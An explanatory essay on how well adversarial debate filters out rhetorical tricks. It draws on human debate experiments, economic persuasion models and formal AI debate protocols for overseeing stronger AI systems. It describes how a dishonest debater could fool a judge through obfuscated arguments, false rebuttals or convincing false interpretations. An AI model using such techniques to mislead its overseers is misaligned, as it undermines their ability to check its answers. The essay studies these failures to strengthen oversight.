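# How well adversarial debate filters out rhetorical tricks, and how much depends on the judge

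## The question and how being fooled is measured

In adversarial debate, two advocates argue for opposing answers to a question, each can rebut the other, and a judge picks one answer. The judge may be a person, a panel, an audience that votes or, in recent experiments, a language model. Common-law courts rely on a version of debate, and students compete in it at schools and universities. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have studied it because people increasingly have to check answers from AI systems that know more than they do. A second system with an incentive to attack the answer might make that possible. The worry in all these settings is that the judge will pick the side that argues better, even when it is wrong.

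Suppose a town council has to decide whether to extend a street-lighting scheme. A salesman for the lighting firm says the new lights cut burglary, citing a 30% fall in break-ins in the year after they were installed. He shows a slide of regression output and talks about robust standard errors. The lights actually had no effect on burglary. When he speaks alone (one-sided persuasion), he is hard to resist because the 30% fall is real, the statistics look professional and nobody in the room has another explanation. In a debate, an opponent points out that burglary also fell by 30% in the neighbouring towns, none of which bought new lights, and that standard errors have no bearing on that. A councillor who follows her argument has no reason left to credit the lights.

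The slide was a rhetorical trick, meaning a feature of presentation that sways a judge without bearing on whether the claim is true. The fallacy it relied on, which treated "after the lights" as "because of the lights", was also a rhetorical trick.

### Two filters

The false claim failed because the opponent found the neighbouring figures and the councillors saw why they mattered. Either step can fail on its own. If the opponent never looks beyond the town, even a very good judge has only the salesman's evidence, though she might think to ask for a comparison. If the opponent does present the figures, the council may still hear only two experts disagreeing about statistics and side with the one who has the more polished presentation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises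 it as one.

Both failures turn up in practice. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about short stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. This information asymmetry stands in for the one between experts and a supervisor who knows less. The researchers then tagged each debate that the judge got wrong with one or more causes. In 46% of these debates, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence, and in 21% the debaters had not properly answered each other. In 38%, the honest debater had made a clear argument and the judge had missed it. A quarter of the wrong verdicts came from judges who stopped after a single round, so a hasty judge can leave the opponent no chance to rebut. These percentages are only a rough guide, because they describe about two dozen wrong verdicts and the taggers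 knew the right answers.

### The premise that refuting is easier than lying

The idea of using debate to supervise AI comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). In its zero-sum game, two AI systems see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true, useful information. The two systems may choose the same answer, but most later experiments assign the right answer to one and a wrong answer to the other. The proposal rests on a proof about idealised judges and the central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving et al. say that whether this claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

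Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a photograph that the two debaters can see and the judge cannot. Alice truthfully says that it shows a cat, and that the centre of a small rectangle she has drawn is the cat's green eye. Bob has to say it is a dog, so he explains the green as a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also make the top or bottom of the rectangle green. Bob then needs another lie to explain why there is no green there. This goes on until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice is allowed to reveal. Lying is harder because a true account already fits the surrounding facts, while a liar has to invent details that fit them as an opponent looks for inconsistencies. Irving and colleagues played this game informally and found lying extremely difficult once the players knew how to play well, but they reported no formal test with human judges.

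The photograph is an easy case, though, because the judge can look at it to settle the dispute. Many false claims are short, attractive and in line with what people already expect, but take a long time to refute. "Burglary fell after the lights went up" takes a few seconds to say. To rebut it, the opponent has to explain why a before-and-after figure needs a comparison town, and if the salesman objects that the comparison town hired more police that year, she has to explain even more. A long explanation also gives the liar more to attack, since he needs only one step that the judge finds doubtful, even if every step is true.

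The 2018 paper offers a partial answer to the problem of short, attractive falsehoods that need a long explanation to refute. A debate only has to follow one disputed line of argument until it reaches a point the judge can settle. In one of the paper's examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice says the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. Neither has to list every merit of either place. But the judge has to let the line of argument finish and accept that one refuted point is enough to lose. Alaska would have won if the debate had stopped at the passport objection. Irving and colleagues doubt that people will naturally treat one refuted point as decisive. If Bob makes an emotionally convincing point and a weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge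 may still believe the convincing one. Short, attractive falsehoods therefore remain a problem when judges do not follow that rule, or when the line of argument ends in something they cannot check.

False rebuttals are another problem. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* points out that whether a debater should call out a lie depends on how hard the lie is to find and how easily the judge can be brought to see it. The essay imagines a person who plans delivery routes with an AI adviser and approves any route described as "democratic" or "peaceful" without checking the distance. That blind spot is harmless if the person can correct it once an opponent explains it. The problem arises if true arguments also have convincing but false rebuttals. If every argument has a convincing rebuttal, whoever speaks last wins, and a critic in the comments adds that no scoring method based on the judge's reactions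 could then single out honesty. The essay's author mostly concedes this but hopes that honest rebuttals are easier to find than dishonest ones, which is close to the 2018 premise.

The debaters' skill affects how the evidence should be read, because honest debaters may easily beat mediocre liars and still lose to good ones. Kovařík and Carey (2019), who note in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* that debaters can have an incentive to confuse the judge or stall, therefore propose rating a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer. No experiment with human debaters can be sure of meeting this demanding standard. Michael and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that their judges may have done well partly because the dishonest side played badly.

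### What makes a judge hard to fool

Sophistication in a judge covers several things, and a person can have one without the others, so saying that debate needs a sophisticated judge is not specific enough.

Subject knowledge is the most obvious. A councillor who has worked with crime statistics may think of the neighbouring towns before the opponent mentions them. Reasoning skill is the ability to follow an argument on an unfamiliar subject. A councillor who reasons well can grasp the comparison once she hears it, even if she has never seen a crime figure. Good epistemic practice is the habit of checking the evidence, weighing the other side, noticing what is missing, and claiming no more confidence than one's record supports. Very clever people can lack it. Knowledge of tricks helps a judge but can also mislead her. Someone who has learned to distrust jargon will discount the regression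 slide, but may also discount a sound analysis that needs technical terms.

Whether a judge uses any of this depends on her incentives. The councillor may want the lights for reasons of her own, or may just want to go home. Experimenters try to motivate judges. Liu and colleagues paid judges $4.50 plus a 50-cent bonus for a correct verdict, and Michael and colleagues paid by the hour but ranked judges on a leaderboard.

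Prior beliefs may be the hardest part to handle. Irving and colleagues ask what happens if Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, and they worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one agrees with its conclusion instead of by its logic. In the psychology research they cite, measures of cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted who showed the bias, and people who could think up alternative versions of the premises showed less of it. Findings on time pressure conflicted. Irving and colleagues also suggest a majority vote of several judges, which helps against scattered mistakes but not against a systematic error that most of the judges share. Many debate experiments leave prior beliefs out by design. In 91% of the story debates, the judge started between 45% and 55% confident in the right answer, and Michael and colleagues say they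 did not test judges with strong views.

### Comparisons and scores

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is the basic measure. Measuring it requires questions with known answers, and the answer keys are sometimes faulty. Michael and colleagues estimated that even a judge who understood everything would agree with their answer key only about 92.5% of the time.

An accuracy figure is also hard to interpret unless we know how the judge would have answered without the debate. The simplest comparison is with the judge's earlier answer. If the judge states a probability for each answer before and after the debate, the gain in bits is log₂(p after / p before), where p is the probability given to the right answer. Moving from 50% to 80% gains 0.68 bits, while moving from 50% to 20% loses 1.32. A judge who is talked into a confident mistake therefore gets a negative score.

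Researchers usually measure what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and takes the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to the ordinary case of a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. In the story experiment, judges were right after 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies with people. Such a gap may overstate the benefit of debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) warns that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. One remedy is open consultancy, where the adviser chooses which answer to defend.

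Consultancy also differs from debate in two ways, because the judge hears only one side and nobody rebuts it. "Double consultancy" separates these differences by giving the judge an adviser for each answer without letting the advisers reply to each other. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people oversee AI advice, this was the strongest baseline in the study that introduced it. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) prefer the "agent score difference", which measures how far a procedure favours truth-telling over deception and can be applied to any procedure.

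None of these figures isolates the effect of a trick. For that, Liu and colleagues put the trick sometimes on the true side and sometimes on the false side and measured the shift toward whichever side used it. The shift is half the difference between how often judges choose a side when it has the trick and how often they choose it when its opponent does. Say the true side wins 70% of debates when it uses jargon and 50% when the false side uses it. The shift is 10 percentage points. Yet if each side has the jargon half the time, accuracy comes out at 60%, which may be just what it was with no jargon at all. Accuracy would then show nothing wrong with judges whom jargon pushes around. (The shift in the actual experiment, over four kinds of trick, was 8.6 points.)

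Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups verdicts into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin. A score of zero is perfect. For final verdicts, Michael and colleagues found an error of 0.11 in debates between people and 0.17 in consultancies with people. Even in the debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. This matters if someone plans to act on the confident verdicts and send the doubtful ones back.

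### Telling good arguments from bad, or just saying no more often

A judge can become harder to fool by getting better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones (discrimination) or by accepting fewer arguments of any kind (a change of response criterion). Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, measures the two separately. Suppose a judge who hears single arguments accepts 80% of the sound ones (hits) and 40% of the unsound ones (false alarms). After being warned about rhetorical tricks, she accepts 65% of the sound ones and 25% of the unsound ones.

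Discrimination, d′, is z(hits) − z(false alarms), where z turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Here d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.09, before the warning and 0.39 − (−0.67), or about 1.06, after it. The criterion, c, is −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)], and a higher value means a more reluctant judge.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Sound arguments accepted | 80% | 65% |
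| Unsound arguments accepted | 40% | 25% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| Criterion, c | −0.29 | +0.14 |
| Correct verdicts if half the arguments are sound | 70% | 70% |

After the warning, the judge is fooled much less often but is no better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. Whether the warning helps depends on how many of the arguments she hears are sound. Her share of correct verdicts rises from 64% to 73% if four in five arguments are unsound, but falls from 76% to 67% if four in five are sound. A study that showed people only misleading arguments would make the warning look like a success, because it would not measure how often they had started to reject sound ones.

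In a debate the judge has to pick one side, so a general reluctance to believe anybody affects both sides equally and doesn't change the verdict. If this judge compared a sound argument with an unsound one, and the rebuttals added nothing, the standard model predicts that she would choose the sound one about 78% of the time before the warning and 77% after it. A bias toward one side, such as whoever speaks first or sounds more like an expert, can still distort her verdict.

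## What economic models say about credulous and sceptical judges

In economic models of persuasion, a sceptical judge believes every document she sees but also asks what the advocate has left out and why. A credulous judge believes the same documents and treats them as the whole story. "Sceptical" here has a narrower meaning than a general reluctance to believe anybody.

The distinction bears on what Little, in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, calls the central puzzle of the subject, which is why anyone would listen to a speaker who they know is trying to change their mind. One of the five answers Little reviews is that the judge can verify what the speaker says. An advocate who can hide documents but cannot forge them can only show the judge real ones, and the judge can also learn a lot from what the advocate hides.

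### How a sceptical judge gets the truth out of one advocate

The argument goes back at least to Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Suppose a file holds ten documents, each favouring either A or B. The judge knows that there are ten and that A's advocate has read them all. She doesn't know how many favour A and, to keep the arithmetic easy, we assume she thinks every number from zero to ten is equally likely. The advocate can show her either the whole file or none of it, and he wants her to believe that as many documents as possible favour A.

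Suppose the judge starts by assuming that a closed file holds the average number of documents for A, which is five. An advocate with six or more then does better by opening his file. The judge can work that out, so she concludes that a closed file holds five or fewer, or 2.5 on average. Now an advocate with three, four or five does better by opening his. That leaves files with zero, one or two, which average one, so an advocate with two opens his. The average then falls to a half, and an advocate with one opens his too. Only a file with no documents for A stays closed. No rule requires disclosure, but at each step a closed file makes the stronger remaining cases look worse than they are, so those advocates open theirs. Economists call this unravelling.

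The reasoning also works when the advocate for A can choose which individual documents to show. He would have shown any document that favoured A, so the judge counts every missing document for B. If some documents damage his case more than others, a judge who assumes the worst about hidden ones gives him a reason to show her the mildly damaging ones. This may partly explain why biased experts volunteer facts against themselves, a habit that *Strategic Argumentation* sets out to explain. One of its examples is an advertisement for the dBase IV software, which disclosed that the product cost more than its competitors and handled errors less well.

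### Ten documents, seven for A and three for B

Now suppose the file contains seven documents for A and three for B, and A is the right answer. Each document independently points to the right answer two times out of three, so each one doubles the odds of the answer it supports. A judge who starts at 50% and reads the whole file reaches odds of 2⁷ to 2³, or 16 to 1, which is 94% confidence in A.

| Who presents | Credulous judge's count (A–B) | Her confidence in A | Sceptical judge's count (A–B) | Her confidence in A |
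|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's advocate alone | 7–0 | 99% | 7–3 | 94% |
| B's advocate alone | 0–3 | 11% | 7–3 | 94% |
| Both | 7–3 | 94% | 7–3 | 94% |

When A's advocate speaks alone, both judges choose A, and the credulous judge's only error is being too sure. The danger arises when B's advocate speaks alone, because the credulous judge sees three documents that all favour B and gives B a probability of 89%. The sceptical judge sees the same three documents but also considers what the other seven might contain.

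When both advocates speak, the credulous judge gets to 94% without considering anyone's motives, because each side brings the documents that the other left out. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a judge may not need competition if she is strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the relevant variables and what the parties want. If she isn't, competition is not enough in general, but it can reduce or even eliminate her need for sophistication and prior knowledge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. It can do the same if she is trying to advance the parties' own welfare, presumably because a party that sees her about to make a bad choice for everyone has a reason to correct her. In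 other settings she needs both competing advocates and a sceptical attitude.

A sceptical judge who hears from only one advocate has to know how much evidence exists and which verdict the advocate wants. If she thinks the file holds only seven documents, an advocate who shows her seven favouring A seems to have shown her everything. If she doesn't know that the advocate favours A, she can't tell which side a missing document would help. She needs to know much less when two advocates oppose each other, and this is the best theoretical reason to expect debate to work with an ordinary judge. The argument holds if the documents are genuine, the advocates want opposite verdicts, each can find the evidence that helps their side, and the judge can absorb everything they present.

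### Breaking the assumptions

Forgery cancels out when both sides are equally good at it. If each advocate slips in two fake documents that the judge can't tell from real ones, the credulous judge's count goes from 7–3 to 9–5. A still leads by four, and only the lead affects the odds, so the judge's confidence in A stays at 94%. But if only B's advocate can forge, and he adds five documents, the count is 7–8 and B wins.

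A sceptical judge can correct for inflated claims if she knows how much each side inflates. *Conventional versus Final-Offer Arbitration* (Fluet and Gabuthy, 2014) models such an arbitrator. In conventional arbitration she may choose any settlement, while in final-offer arbitration she must pick one of the parties' two offers. The parties spend less on misrepresentation in final-offer arbitration, but the arbitrator makes larger errors. A debate between two fixed answers also forces a choice, but the comparison is loose because one answer is usually right and the other wrong, whereas the offers are two points on a scale. Vaccari (2023) makes the more general point that a decision maker can always get the right answer from well-informed interested parties if misreporting costs them too much, but that in many situations it doesn't cost them enough to ensure this.

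It is easy to overestimate how far rival advocates' interests conflict. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) describes a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart of one model's lifetime cost, including fuel. A second salesman from a rival firm would attack the chart, but neither is likely to mention that a repair might save the old furnace. A credulous customer would learn which furnace is better without hearing that she might not need a new one. Similarly, two advocates who both want A would hide the same three documents.

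So far the advocate has read the whole file. If he might have missed a document, his silence is ambiguous and the unravelling stops early. Suppose a single document is equally likely to favour A or B, and A's advocate has a 60% chance of finding it. When he shows nothing, the chance that it favours B is 0.5/0.7, or 71%, whereas the sceptic in the earlier example could be certain. A sceptical judge who has to guess which side the document favours will be right 80% of the time. A credulous judge, who tosses a coin whenever the advocate is silent, will be right 65% of the time. If B also has an advocate with a 60% chance of finding the document, the credulous judge's accuracy rises to 80% and the sceptical judge's stays at 80%, so in this example adding an opponent helps a credulous judge as much as scepticism would.

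That changes when one side searches better than the other. Suppose A's advocate finds the document 90% of the time and B's only 30%. The credulous judge tosses a coin when neither produces it, and is right 80% of the time overall. The sceptical judge reasons that A's advocate would almost certainly have found a document that helped him, so she counts the silence against A and is right 95% of the time overall.

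In effect, she has put the burden of proof on the better-informed side. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, built a theory of adversarial procedure around the judge's ability to do this, and compared it with inquisitorial procedure, in which the arbitrator investigates for herself. Shin finds the adversarial procedure strictly superior even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties, because she can learn from contests that look inconclusive by allocating the burden of proof well. In the example, an arbitrator who searched for the document herself with a 60% chance of success would be right only 80% of the time. The example is much simpler than Shin's model, and the two procedures tie in it if the advocates are equally good at searching. Unequal information therefore need not damage a debate if the judge knows which side has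 more of it, although a credulous judge gets no benefit from the imbalance.

Money and effort also limit the search. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that the adversarial procedure always delivers a given level of justice at lower social cost. They still think the inquisitorial procedure may be better, because in an adversarial system each party's wealth limits what it can spend on investigating. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard* (2024) accounts for the computation a person or machine needs to produce a persuasive message, which few economic theories of persuasion have considered. An honest advocate may want to expose a falsehood but lack the resources for the search. More motivation doesn't help when an argument is obfuscated, meaning that neither debater can find the faulty step.

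Finally, the judge may not have time to see every document. If each advocate can present only three, the count is 3–3, and even a sceptical judge can't tell which side the file favours, because a file with seven documents for B would have produced the same hearing. If each can present four, A's advocate shows four and B's shows three. The credulous judge counts 4–3 and is 67% confident in A. The sceptical judge notices that B's advocate didn't use his fourth slot, concludes that he had nothing else to show, and works out that the file must be 7–3 in A's favour. So scepticism can still be useful when both sides speak. *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (2023), a set of lecture slides, gives a musical example of the time limit: somebody who can play two pieces cannot prove it if there is only time to play one.

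Time limits also favour the side with a few striking exhibits over the side with many ordinary ones. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, assume that an adversarial court bases its decision on the difference between the two parties' most favourable pieces of evidence, while an idealised inquisitorial court averages a sample. If each advocate in the example shows only his best document, a file of seven against three looks even. Kobayashi and Froeb find that neither regime is always better, because the parties know more but the inquisitor is neutral.

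### Advocates who commission their own evidence

In many disputes, the evidence doesn't exist until somebody pays for it. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2022) considers lobbyists on both sides of a climate bill, with exactly opposed interests, who commission reports from experts of their choice. A politician sees how each lobbyist designed the study and what it found, and updates her beliefs correctly.

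Typically, the politician learns the whole truth in every equilibrium, meaning every combination of strategies in which no lobbyist would gain by switching. Suppose she votes for the bill whenever she thinks it more likely than not that climate change is a serious threat, and the reports leave her at 60%. The bill then passes for certain. A study that settled the question would have a 40% chance of favouring the corporate lobbyist and defeating the bill, so he would gain by commissioning one. If the reports left her at 40%, the environmental lobbyist would gain from such a study for the same reason. Whenever the politician is left in doubt, one of the lobbyists can do better by revealing more.

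The result depends on the lobbyists having enough possible studies to run. It still holds if each lobbyist has only one type of study but can repeat it as often as he likes, subject to a mild technical condition. If the choice of studies is very limited, adding an opponent can leave the politician with less information. Ravindran and Cui also cite other models in which competition reduces disclosure, and *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* uses a single mechanism to explain why disclosure increases in some settings and decreases in others. The prediction of full revelation is therefore fragile even with a perfectly rational judge, and laboratory tests with competing experts have not always confirmed it.

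### When the advocates agree on the facts

All these judges interpret a document correctly once they have it, so they would see how little the street-light salesman's figure proved. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) drops that assumption. In its theory, everybody has the same facts, and advocates compete by offering interpretations of them. The judge cannot come up with new interpretations herself. She adopts whichever one makes the facts most probable, given her prior beliefs.

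The main example is an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor wants to predict whether the sixth will succeed. She starts by treating every value of the entrepreneur's chance of success, θ, between 0 and 1 as equally likely. In truth, θ is the same for all the startups, so the record of all five implies a 57% chance of success for the sixth. The entrepreneur's promoter says that something changed after the second failure and only the last three startups count, which raises the estimate to 80%.

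The investor compares how well the two readings fit the record. The probability of the record under the true reading is ∫θ³(1−θ)²dθ = 1/60, or 1.7%. Under the promoter's reading, it is ∫(1−θ)²dθ × ∫θ³dθ = 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or 8.3%. The false reading fits five times better because the promoter chose the turning point after seeing the results. The investor therefore rejects the true reading, even though she has heard it and compared the two fairly by her own standard.

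There are limits to what a credulous judge can be led to believe. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that the further a reading moves her from her prior beliefs, the less well it can fit the evidence. Suppose a client thinks there is a 20% chance that an investment fund is good, and his broker needs to raise this to 50%. That multiplies the probability by 2.5, so any reading that achieves it can give the fund's past returns a probability of at most 1/2.5, or 40%. If the client's existing reading gives those returns a higher probability than that, the broker fails. People are easiest to mislead about facts they find surprising, and about noisy data such as share prices, which even the correct explanation fits badly.

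An opponent can exploit the same limit. If the promoter offers a reading of the record that makes the investor more optimistic, a rival who wants her to stay away can offer one that fits better and moves her less. The promoter can then do the same to the rival. If she is open to any reading, the contest ends only when one of them claims that this record was bound to happen however good the entrepreneur was. That claim fits the record perfectly but gives her no information about the entrepreneur, so she returns to her original 50%.

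In this example the debate still helps, since 50% is closer to the correct 57% than the promoter's 80%. But it helps by leading the investor to disregard the evidence, and the loss grows with the strength of that evidence. If the entrepreneur had succeeded 20 times out of 20, the true reading would give 95%, and the debate would still leave her at 50%. When she will consider only some readings, competition reduces the evidence's effect on her beliefs without eliminating it. Aina and Mojoli also study contests of this kind in *Competing in Tailored Stories*, and find that the judge's beliefs vary with the advocates' incentives.

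Honest advocates do badly if they insist on telling the true story. When the investor is open to any interpretation, a promoter who faces only the true story can raise her belief to 99%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam then consider a defender of the true conclusion who will tell any story that brings her belief to 57%. One false story does exactly that, and it fits the record 29 times better than the true one. Against this defender, the promoter can raise her belief to no more than 76%. Debate may therefore fail to reward truthful argument, because the best way to defend a true conclusion may be a neat but false explanation.

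Schwartzstein and Sunderam apply the theory to juries. They distinguish facts that are closed to interpretation, such as blood on the defendant's hands at the scene, from facts that are open to it, such as a poor alibi. If both lawyers are skilled and the jurors will entertain any reading of the open facts, the jury reaches the verdict it would have reached from its prior beliefs and the closed facts alone, however much open evidence there is. The order of the arguments can also matter, because once jurors have absorbed the prosecutor's story and made it their new starting point, the defence may be unable to undo its effect.

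This is the result that speaks to rhetorical tricks. Milgrom and Roberts, Shin, and Ravindran and Cui are concerned with evidence that one side withholds or never produces. Schwartzstein and Sunderam keep the two problems apart with a simple sum. If V is the judge's payoff from acting on a given reading, the average effect of persuasion on her is

E[V(true reading) − V(her own reading)] + E[V(advocate's reading) − V(true reading)].

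In their online appendix, Schwartzstein and Sunderam call the first term the information component and the second the framing component. If the judge already has the true reading, the information component is zero and persuasion can only hurt her. The theory covers only one kind of trick, the misleading interpretation. It would apply to "burglary fell because of the lights" but not to the slide of regression output, because jargon, length and polish have no effect on a judge who cares only about fit.

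The opponent's reply also matters. If she says the fall was probably chance, she offers a rival reading of the same figure, and the councillors may choose whichever story is neater. If she brings burglary figures from the neighbouring towns, she adds a fact that the salesman left out. This helps most if the councillors accept that the new figures can be read in only one way, because Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that such evidence constrains a persuader more than ambiguous evidence does.

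General distrust is a poor remedy. Schwartzstein and Sunderam consider a judge who requires an advocate's story to fit the data better when she knows the advocate is biased. She becomes less responsive to all evidence, including good evidence, and can still be misled. She does not account for the fact that the advocate chose his story after seeing the data.

New data can expose such a story. In the management book *Good to Great*, Jim Collins picked 11 companies with 15 years of exceptional share returns and argued that they had leapt to greatness. When he wrote it, the idea that something had changed at these companies explained their returns eight times better than the idea that nothing had. With nearly 20 more years of returns, during which the companies did slightly worse than the market, it explained them 25% less well. Collins replied to critics that a winning streak is worth analysing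 even if the company can't keep it up, which Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest may be a new story fitted to the new facts. They note that later data would constrain a persuader more if he could not change his story. A judge could get some of that protection by making each advocate predict what further evidence would show.

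## What formal debate protocols assume about their judges

The judges in the economic models have to take in everything the advocates present. Computer scientists have designed debates in which the judge checks only one small step, even if the full argument would take years to read. Length and polish should matter less in these debates, because the judge doesn't have to form an impression of the whole case. But the debaters have to lead the judge to the step that matters, and the judge has to evaluate it correctly.

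### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers, which also works with small numbers. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says there are seven. The rules require her to split the range in half and give a count for each half. She correctly counts four primes below 8, so she has to claim three from 8 to 15, although there are only two. Bob disputes that count, and Alice splits the range again, claiming one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the second count, so she claims one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15. After one more split, she claims that 15 is prime. Alice loses because the judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5.

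The judge has only added up a few numbers and tested one of them. A debate about the primes below a billion would take 30 splits, and the judge would still test only one number. If Alice had said six at the start, Bob would have had no false count to dispute. Debaters can split any step-by-step argument the same way. In each round, Alice states what the first half establishes and Bob says which half he disputes, so a 100-step argument shrinks to a single step within seven rounds.

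Irving and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem by replacing the human judge with an algorithm that must run in "polynomial time". This means that the number of steps it takes can grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, which is the usual standard for what a computer can feasibly calculate. Alone, this judge can answer only questions it can solve within that limit. If one adviser supplies an answer with a proof, the judge can also answer questions whose proofs it can check within the limit, much as a person can check a completed sudoku without being able to solve it. Computer scientists call this class of questions NP.

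Each further round of reply and counter-reply extends the range of questions the judge can answer. If the judge can hear as many rounds as it has time to follow, and both debaters play perfectly, it can answer every question in the class PSPACE. These are the questions a computer could answer with similarly limited memory but unlimited time. One example is which player should win from a given position in Go, if the game has a limit on turns. The judge could never work that out alone, but it can watch two perfect players finish the game and count the score. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to check very little of the debate. The number of steps it must check grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, so making the problem a thousand times bigger adds only a fixed number of steps.

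Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy. It assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake about the final step. They infer that a threshold of judging ability exists above which only the debaters' ability limits what debate can do, but they don't know whether people are above it. Even a small step may be too hard for a human judge. In one of their examples, two AI systems debate a proof thousands of pages long, and the dispute comes down to Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The systems can keep narrowing the dispute until a single inference is left, but that inference may still concern mathematical objects the judge has never heard of.

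### When neither debater can find the false step

Bob beat Alice because he knew at every split which count was false. Now suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with a 100-step argument in which one step is wrong. Bob has good independent reasons to think the conclusion is false, so he knows the argument contains a mistake, but neither he nor Alice knows where it is. The judge never errs about an individual step. Bob has to dispute one step, and he has a 1% chance of picking the faulty one. The other 99% of the time, the judge correctly finds that the step is sound, and Alice wins.

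The judge could allow for this by treating one sound step as weak evidence, but even a flawless judge of single steps would then have to read nearly the whole argument to be confident in it, which the debate was supposed to avoid. If the judge starts out 50% confident that the whole argument is sound, one successful check of a random step raises this to 50.3%, 50 checks raise it to 67%, and 90 raise it to 91%. Nor could the judge side with Bob whenever he says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct 100-step argument, and the judge would have no quick way to tell the two cases apart.

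A debater can be sure that an argument contains a mistake without being able to find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from cryptography. A quick test shows that the product of two very large primes is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice says that the product is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of her claims about the ranges is false, but he would have to find a factor to say which.

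A judge might learn to distrust that particular argument, because it depends on a search that nobody can finish. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found subtler cases in 2020, when they tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they were studying. These arguments were long and intricate, but so were many of the honest ones. An expert may feel that an argument is needlessly messy, but that feeling comes from solving many similar problems and is hard to justify to a judge step by step. Barnes and Christiano did not systematically test whether other experts could find the mistakes, so better opponents might have found them.

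The 2018 theorem avoids the problem because a debater with unlimited computing power would find the faulty step. When the honest debater's power is limited, the judge can rely on an argument only if it is short enough to check or would still hold despite many mistakes. An earlier protocol by Brown-Cohen and two colleagues (2024) makes the debaters write out the complete argument in terms the judge could follow. This stops Alice from hiding a mistake in a part she never spells out, but it gives up much of the saving. If she had written a large program, she would have to document how and why every piece worked.

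### Putting a probability on each step

The prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She breaks that claim down in turn, Bob gives new probabilities, and they continue until they reach a claim small enough for a human to judge directly.

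Alice gains if Bob's probability was wrong in the direction she predicted and loses if it was wrong in the other direction, by an amount that depends on how far off he was. Until the last round, the protocol checks Bob's earlier probability against his new ones, so he can't contradict himself unnoticed. In the last round, it checks his probability against the human's verdict.

In the 100-step case, Bob says that exactly one step is wrong and that it could be any of them, so each step has a 99% chance of being right and the conclusion is false. If Alice picks a step and says that Bob has underrated it, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the case where she has picked the faulty step, so on average she gains nothing. To do better, she would have to know more than Bob about where the mistake is, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep her advantage small without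 using much more computation than she does. The computation their method needs rises very steeply with the number of claims Bob has to rate at once, so Alice would have to present the 100 steps a few at a time.

An honest Alice now has a harder task. Suppose she knows that all 100 steps are right. Bob can still claim that one of them is wrong and give each step a 99% chance of being right. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only one percentage point on each step, so Alice gains just 0.01 for catching him.

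Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that Alice can find a stable argument, meaning one in which small doubts about the parts cause only modest doubt about the whole. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ measures how delicate the argument is. In the 100-step chain, ρ is 100. They contrast this chain with a claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. If 40 of 60 studies do, ten of the 40 would have to be flawed to remove the majority, so Bob can deny the claim only by giving each favourable study a 25% chance of being flawed. Here ρ is only 4. If the studies are sound, each of Bob's estimates is 25 percentage points too high, and Alice can have him penalised for the error.

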